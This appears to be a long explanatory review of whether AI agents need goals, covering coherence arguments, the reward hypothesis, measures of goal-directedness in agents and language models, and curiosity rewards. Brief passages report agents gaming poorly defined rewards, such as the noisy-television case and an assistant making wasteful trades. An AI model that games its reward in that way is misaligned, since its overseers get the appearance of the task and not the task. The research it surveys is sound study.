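If a goal is any function that an agent could be maximising, Shah's construction gives every agent a goal, but only by copying the agent's behaviour into the function. A goal must rule out some behaviour to explain anything, and coherence alone rules out none. Shah therefore argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that even a superintelligent agent need not have a goal.

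*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. "Win the game" is a short description of what a chess program maximises, but describing the function U takes as long as listing all the agent's choices. Goal-directedness would then depend on how well a goal summarises behaviour, which is a different question from whether rationality requires a goal.

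### When only outcomes count

Gustafsson considers a similar objection to money-pump arguments. Someone might prefer A to B, but prefer B to "A when I could have had A for free". Treating the two versions of A as different outcomes breaks the cycle, but if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. He proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. This restores some of the axioms' force, but it requires a view about which differences are worth caring about. A philosopher can defend such a view for people, but predicting a machine's behaviour requires knowing which differences will actually affect its choices.

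If an agent cares only about which contract it ends up with and how much money it has left, paying $60 to get back to A is a pure loss. The same goes for Alice if all she wants is fruit. When preferences are only about final outcomes or resources, the coherence argument does constrain behaviour. The agent can't pay to end up where it started, and it has to trade one resource for another at consistent rates.

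But the restriction already supplies most of the goal. An agent that wants as much fruit as possible has a goal, and coherence only keeps it from wasting fruit. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is still coherent. The restriction also excludes some ordinary purposes. Someone who wants to sing a song all the way through cares about the whole sequence, and wouldn't be satisfied just to reach the state of having sung the last note.

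Grace thinks Shah's reply leaves out probability and what goes on inside the agent. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. And although an observer can always invent a utility function that fits the behaviour, the agent's actual preferences may conflict, which would give it a reason to change.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. These trades could maximise some strange utility function. But if the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to stop making such deals. The people who make or use it have a similar reason to fix it, and competition might favour assistants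 that don't waste money.

Grace expects these changes to make a system more goal-directed on average. A system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. A consistent exchange rate reduces waste, so the system pursues its aims more effectively.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks coherence has no bearing on how real systems will behave. It is weaker as an argument that agents need goals, because it starts with an agent that already wants money or balls. Grace acknowledges that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

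### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He checked the results cited as coherence theorems and found that none states that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms with losses, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on further assumptions about how agents choose.

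Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The agent could instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap.

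Gaps in your preferences allow you to make trades that leave you worse off, but don't require you to. You might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. To avoid this, Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, you would keep the album. He argues that an agent with this policy is safe from every money pump against incomplete preferences and never has to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Because its preferences are incomplete, no utility function can represent it as maximising expected utility.

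Gustafsson's arguments assume that a choice should depend only on the options that are still ahead. Thornley's policy breaks this rule, because the agent has to remember what it turned down. Philosophers can dispute whether a rational person should let past options matter, but an engineer could certainly build a machine that remembers them, so avoiding exploitation doesn't require maximising expected utility. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, gives a precise statement of the supposed theorem and a proof that it is false in general. Thornley's agent doesn't maximise a single function, but it still has preferences and may still have goals.

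### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the idea that every purpose amounts to maximising something. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis proposes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...", where a scalar is a single number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what conditions a purpose must meet for the reward hypothesis to be true. They treat a purpose as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. The preferences may belong to the agent or to its designer. A reward captures these preferences if it ranks policies in the same order.

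The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee a reward of some kind. At each step, the agent can receive the amount by which the latest event raised the utility of the history so far. But working out this reward may require a complete memory of the past. Researchers normally want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. They prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, such that

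u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and t·h is t followed by h. The discount factor can vary with the kind of step. Each axiom excludes some purposes that people might have.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, an agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Someone who wants to be both just and merciful may be unable to compare the options when justice and mercy conflict. Abel and colleagues give the everyday example of comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast.

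Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when the difference is too small to taste, but prefers the sweeter cup when the difference is large enough to taste. If this person can taste a difference of two lumps but not one, they violate transitivity by preferring one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

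Independence means that adding the same chance of some third thing to two options can't change which one is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple or chocolate to one that gives you a banana or chocolate. This condition excludes purposes that give special weight to certainty, though it seems harmless. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each.

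Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Suppose a delivery robot's purpose is to avoid any risk of hitting a pedestrian and, among equally safe plans, to be as quick as possible. A nine-minute trip with no risk of a collision is better than a ten-minute trip with no risk, but a nine-minute trip with even the smallest risk is worse. No probability of a collision makes the two trips equally good, so the robot's preferences violate continuity.

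Temporal indifference means that adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the preference between them, by the factor γ(t), but can't create, reverse or enlarge it. Wanting to visit as many different places as possible violates this axiom. An animal with that purpose is indifferent between visiting the east well and the west well. But if it has just been to the west well, it prefers the east well, so the first step has created a preference.

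The formal test involves two gambles. Without discounting, the animal should be indifferent between them:

- an equal chance of "west, then east" or "west only"
- an equal chance of "west, then west" or "east only"

The first gamble gives an average of 1.5 different places and the second gives 1, so the animal prefers the first. Even with discounting, a Markov reward could capture the purpose only if the animal's observations included a record of where it had been, like the count of past visits that turns a novelty bonus into an ordinary reward.

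None of these purposes seems absurd, except perhaps the coffee drinker's, so the reward hypothesis is too strong if it covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they exclude when they write down a reward, but they don't want researchers to give up rewards. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must have a purpose. An agent that is indifferent between all histories satisfies all five axioms, and a reward of zero captures its preferences.

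### Learning without a finish

Abel and colleagues would treat learning as adaptation, in which the agent keeps improving and may never arrive at a final policy, rather than as a search that ends with a solution.

The paper separates having an objective from reaching an end point. It quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which says that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. A reward-maximising agent could therefore learn for as long as it runs. This argument is most convincing when the environment keeps changing or is too large for the agent to master. In a small, fixed MDP, an agent that has found an optimal policy has nothing to gain from further learning. The paper also leaves open how researchers should measure progress when there is no optimal solution to compare an agent with. Its proposal doesn't remove the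 objective, however, because an agent that adapts forever may still be maximising the same reward throughout.

### Why people may build goal-directed systems anyway

Even if rationality doesn't require goals, people may build machines that have them because such machines are useful. Shah thinks this is a much better argument than the one from coherence. People want help with their goals, and it is natural to give a goal to a machine that can work out the steps. A machine that searches for ways to reach a goal can also find methods its designers would never have thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with one of its most famous moves. Shah also considered reinforcement learning the most likely route to systems that exceed human performance, and its mathematics defines the agent's objective as maximising reward over the whole future.

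Shah doubts that these arguments make goal-directed machines inevitable. The argument from usefulness shows only that a person and a machine together need to pursue the person's goals. For example, the person could decide each morning what to do, and the machine could plan only that day's work. He also pointed out that the reinforcement learning agents of the time trained in limited episodes and mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, so their mathematical objective was a poor guide to how far ahead they planned. Intelligent animals have goals, but this is only weak evidence about machines, because evolution produced all of those animals and engineers can use other methods.

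In the comments on Shah's essay, one reader objected that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe. Competition might then push the alternatives back towards goal-directed designs. Shah agreed that this was a significant point against his position, but replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped that developers could be persuaded of this. He later came to think goal-directed systems were more likely than he had before, because deep reinforcement learning now seemed a more plausible route to very capable AI.

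The economic argument is more persuasive than the coherence argument because it relies on what people want from machines, which we can observe. But how strongly it supports giving machines lasting goals depends on the work people assign. If a machine is given instructions for one day, its goal can end that day. A project that takes years requires either a machine with a lasting goal or a person who keeps setting the next task.

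## How to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so finding a function that fits what a system does is not evidence that the system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard, under which we may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this approach the intentional stance, which means treating the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and how it is made.

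*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple, and both predict what it does. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo's policy network can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers with no obvious pattern, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. So a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without planning.

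### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule linking its inputs to its outputs describes it best, and an agent if a function that it optimises describes it best. In their vocabulary, then, an agent has a goal by definition. An observer begins with even odds, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

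Each probability on the right is an average over many hypotheses, either all the goals an agent might have or all the rules a device might follow.

A test of this method used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the square in front of it, which can be one of six kinds, and on its own last move. Its rule book therefore has 24 entries, and more than 10¹⁴ rule books are possible. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it usually takes a best move towards it. The table gives −ln of the probability that each description assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

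| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

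The triangle that changed goals is the most useful case for deciding whether an agent needs a fixed goal. When the calculation required an agent to keep one goal throughout, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description. The score improved to 30.3 only when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. An observer can therefore recognise an agent whose goals change, as long as the changes are rare enough for each goal to help predict the agent's behaviour.

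The test can only return one of its two descriptions, even when neither fits well. For the random triangle, giving every move a probability of ¼ would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. The test also covers only four goals, none of which would describe a triangle trying to visit as many squares as possible.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour compared with chance. In the paper's main example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8.

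The first step is to choose a utility function to test. In this example, the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The second step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. Its average utility could be anything from −1, if it always goes the wrong way, to +1. For each attainable average, MEG uses the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way of doing exactly that well. This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

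π(a|s) = exp(β·U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·U(s, a′))

where U(s, a) is the average utility of action a in situation s, and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. When β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more often.

The last step is to find the policy in this family that best predicts the real mouse's moves, and compare it with guessing left or right with equal probability. The best value is β = ln 2, which gives a 0.8 probability of moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this policy and ln ½ = −0.69 under guessing. The difference is 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

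A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. But a mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

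If the observer doesn't know what goal the system might have, they compute MEG for each utility function in a class and keep the highest score. The class must not include functions of the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, for the same reason that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

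MEG doesn't reliably distinguish ends from means. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG score for the nearer outcome will be at least as high. An agent working towards a result next week will therefore also appear to be pursuing whatever it must influence tomorrow to get there.

Broad goals also score lower than narrow ones. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. They widened the target from one square to four squares in each direction along the edges of the grid. The score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by chance. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

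MEG uses randomness as its baseline for having no goal, which is a drawback for studying open-ended agents. An agent that chose every available action with equal probability in every state would score zero for every utility function, even if its designers had built it to maximise the entropy of its actions and it did so perfectly.

### Which goal, and whose?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching hard gets the same goal-directedness score as one wandering about. A stone that wanted cheese would pose the same problem, because it can't move and so its behavior couldn't reveal the goal.

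MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour in the empty grid is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This objection is weaker if we read the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say we should. Watching a mouse in an empty grid tells us almost nothing about whether it wants cheese, but we could learn more by adding cheese.

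The objection that the same behaviour can fit both narrower and broader goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. Its goal may or may not include eating right away. Offering it bread or feeding it beforehand could rule out some of these possibilities, but each result would leave finer distinctions open. This is a good reason to doubt that behaviour alone can identify one exact goal, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the mouse's behaviour is organised around food.

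Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two are competing for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and an observer can't tell which without modelling what each mouse expects of the other. Game theory has methods for this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are competing or cooperating. MEG assumes a single decision-maker, which is a serious practical limit when applying it to AI systems that work among people and other AI systems.

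### Empty or only relative?

The scores so far have all depended on choices by the observer, such as which outcomes to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They divide the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency into four, and claim that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice:

- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings
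- which variables could count as causes of its actions
- what makes a goal meaningful
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Together, these choices make up a reference frame. When a person uses a stick, for example, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or around both. The choice of goal is just as open. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

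Asking whether a system has a goal is only meaningful if some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. By that standard, a frame that gives the rock a goal is a bad one, because the goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts. Once observers agree on a frame, the answer no longer depends on the observer. Anyone who tests the 0.8 mouse with the same utility function will get 0.19 nats. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts.

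Even observers who want the best predictions may disagree about whether a system is pursuing a goal, because they differ in knowledge and computing power. Orseau and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device, by adding a program that works out the best action for each goal. The length of that program limits how much better the agent description can predict, however long the observer watches. Goals are useful mainly to observers who can't do the full calculation, which includes all real observers. So the answer seems to depend on the observer, but the question is still meaningful. Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute this dependence for living things, since they think a cell draws its own boundary and has its own norm.

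### Effort and ability in language models

Language models, which are programs trained on text that can also carry out tasks, raise another difficulty. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

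GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the errors from that test to the true heights of all the blocks and recorded which tower a builder with those estimates would choose. They repeated this 10,000 times to calculate how tall the model's tower would be if it made full use of its abilities.

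Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block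 several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what its measuring ability allowed. To test whether the models were getting lost in long conversations, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The results were generally better than when the models managed the task alone, so length wasn't the full explanation.

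The test measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. Training may also have rewarded short answers and quick completion, which conflict with careful measuring. A model with a low score could therefore have been pursuing another goal rather than lacking one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

### Looking inside

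Internal states might show what a system is aiming at when its behaviour is ambiguous. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a training signal from one, ten or all of the words or word-fragments in each text. A classifier could then distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, even on a different set of mathematics problems. They intended sparse signals as a stand-in for goal-directed training, since an agent that is rarely rewarded has to look further ahead. But the classifier may only have detected how the copies were trained.

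Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable internal signature, because different networks can do the same thing in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but weaker evidence about activations, which show what a network is doing with a particular input.

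In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined behaviour and activations together. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. There were 10 grids of each kind, and the model tried each grid 10 times.

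The model's moves were less accurate on larger and more maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association interfered with its pursuit of the goal in its instructions.

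They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The best kind of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers could use the resulting map to check whether a wrong move made sense given how the model represented the grid. Across the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid.

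This suggests that many of the errors came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid and not from weak pursuit of the goal, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted about 87 per cent of the model's moves, slightly more than the recovered map did.

Other probes recovered part of the model's plan. Before the model's written reasoning, they predicted its next move 41.5 per cent of the time and its next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After the reasoning, they predicted the next move 66.5 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of the recovered map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The model's activations seem to shift from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the immediate choice.

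A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. Replacing every layer at the map comes close to giving the model a different map, so it doesn't locate a stored goal.

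### Stored goals and apparent ones

In 2026, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposed using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. For example, if we turn a thermostat's dial, the room settles at a new temperature, and if we open a window, the heating runs longer to keep the temperature the same. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley from many starting points also looks as if it is aiming for something, but it has no setting to change, so we would have to reshape the valley to send it elsewhere.

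Interventions can also expose a goal that fits the behaviour only by coincidence. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The two goals predict the same moves in a grid where the cheese is the only yellow thing, but different moves if we dye the cheese blue and put a yellow block in the other corner. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change.

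*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that a goal should combine with other goals and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine these into the goal of running it uninjured, and will train differently. If she learns that her usual route is closed, she will find another without needing a new goal. A fixed habit of running that route would not adjust like this, though the two might look the same on a day when the route is open.

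A stored goal doesn't have to be permanent, but some tests reward permanence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades AI systems partly on how stable their goals are. At the lowest level, a system only reacts. At the next, it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at higher levels it keeps the goal despite distractions and moderate disturbances. This grading makes sense for an assistant that should finish the job it was given. But an agent that regularly dropped one goal for another of its own choosing could get a low grade, even if it pursued each goal single-mindedly.

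## Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning give an agent with no assigned task a reason to prefer one action to another, and they shrink as the agent gains experience. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts them with hunger, which returns some time after a meal. The motivation to learn something tends to disappear permanently once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets.

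### Counting visits

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count how often the agent has taken action a in state s, written N(s, a), and add a bonus of β/√N(s, a), where the designer chooses β. The bonus for an action taken four times is half that for an action taken once, and after 100 times it is a tenth. In small worlds, researchers can prove limits on how far an agent with this bonus falls short of the best policy.

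In large worlds a tally of visits is nearly useless, because almost every state is new. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker whose state and action take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each number's range into only ten parts would require a tally with 10²⁶ entries.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the tally with an estimate. Their program learns how probable each screen of a video game is, given the screens so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before it appears and ρ′ is its probability afterwards, the "pseudo-count" is

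N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ = 0.0200 and ρ′ = 0.0297. The screen's actual frequency would change by the same amount if it had appeared in 2 of the first 100 frames and again in the 101st, so its pseudo-count is 2. A screen that has never appeared can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

The bonus in their experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100. They added it to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely earns points. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

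Visit counts still fail if the world contains something that never repeats. A television showing static produces a new image every moment, so an agent that counts images could watch it forever and keep earning the full bonus.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Another approach is to give the agent a model that predicts the result of each action, and use the model's error as the reward. A large error suggests that the agent is somewhere unfamiliar, but the error can be large for uninteresting reasons too. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The agent can't predict the position of each leaf and doesn't need to, but if it were rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, it would stay interested in the leaves.

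Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a network to look at two successive states and work out which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network has to represent things the agent affects, but nothing in its training encourages it to represent the leaves. A second network predicts this representation, φ, for the next state s′. The reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations:

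r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward. In one test, an agent had to find a vest in a maze from the game Doom, at least 270 steps from its starting point. The researchers replaced 40 per cent of its view with white noise. The agent with the learned representation still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

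Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that it learned this because dying early would have limited it to a small part of the game, which it could soon predict. It got no further because crossing a pit required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent kept falling in, so it never received any signal that there was more of the game beyond it.

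A similar obstacle caused an agent to get worse with practice. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more curiosity-driven training on the third level, it covered only 98. It couldn't get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A curiosity reward can therefore fade while there is still more to discover.

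### The noisy television

Prediction error can also fail because it never fades. Suppose an agent can either practise a skill or watch a television showing static. The error in predicting the static is always 0.5. The error in predicting the results of the skill starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.1 with practice:

| Practice session | Error before | Error after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
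| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the reward is the error before each session, the agent gets 0.9 and then 0.6 from practising. A third session would give only 0.4, so it switches to the television, which always gives 0.5. It never switches back, because practising would still give only 0.4 unless the agent forgot some of what it had learned. Over 100 sessions, the agent gets a total reward of 50.5, compared with 11.8 if it had kept practising. It is therefore maximising its reward correctly, and the problem is how the reward is defined.

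If the reward is progress, meaning the fall in error, the agent gets none from watching the television because its error there doesn't change. Practice gives some reward in all five sessions, so the agent finishes learning the skill. After that, neither activity gives any reward, and the agent will prefer anything else it can still learn.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the problem by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received rewards for reaching the last room and for prediction errors. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the last room consistently. Pathak and colleagues' representation didn't prevent this, because it filters out only things the agent can't affect, and this agent could change the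 channel.

Another version of the problem arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) made the game sometimes repeat the agent's last action, so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between the rooms.

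### Rewarding progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded programs for prediction errors in 1990, and the next year proposed rewarding improvement instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later used learning progress to guide exploration in robots. In Schmidhuber (2008), *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores everything it has observed and tries to encode it in as few bits as possible. A model that predicts well can use short codes for events it expects, so better prediction means better compression. The reward is

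r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

where C is the number of bits needed. The old and new models have to encode the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to make progress by moving from a complicated place to a simple one.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from a dark room or a screen of static, because it can already predict the darkness and will never be able to predict the static. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives an example with red boxes that contain learnable patterns and blue boxes that contain noise. Once the agent learns to open the next unopened red box, it can expect progress even in places it has never visited.

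What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that learns only from how often digits follow one another, but a short program can compute them. An agent that learned only from those frequencies would give up on π just as it gives up on static.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, proved that an agent can't earn unlimited reward for progress by exploiting noise, provided the reward meets certain conditions. Their proof relies on the fact that successive changes cancel out:

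(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e_T₋₁ − e_T) = e₀ − e_T

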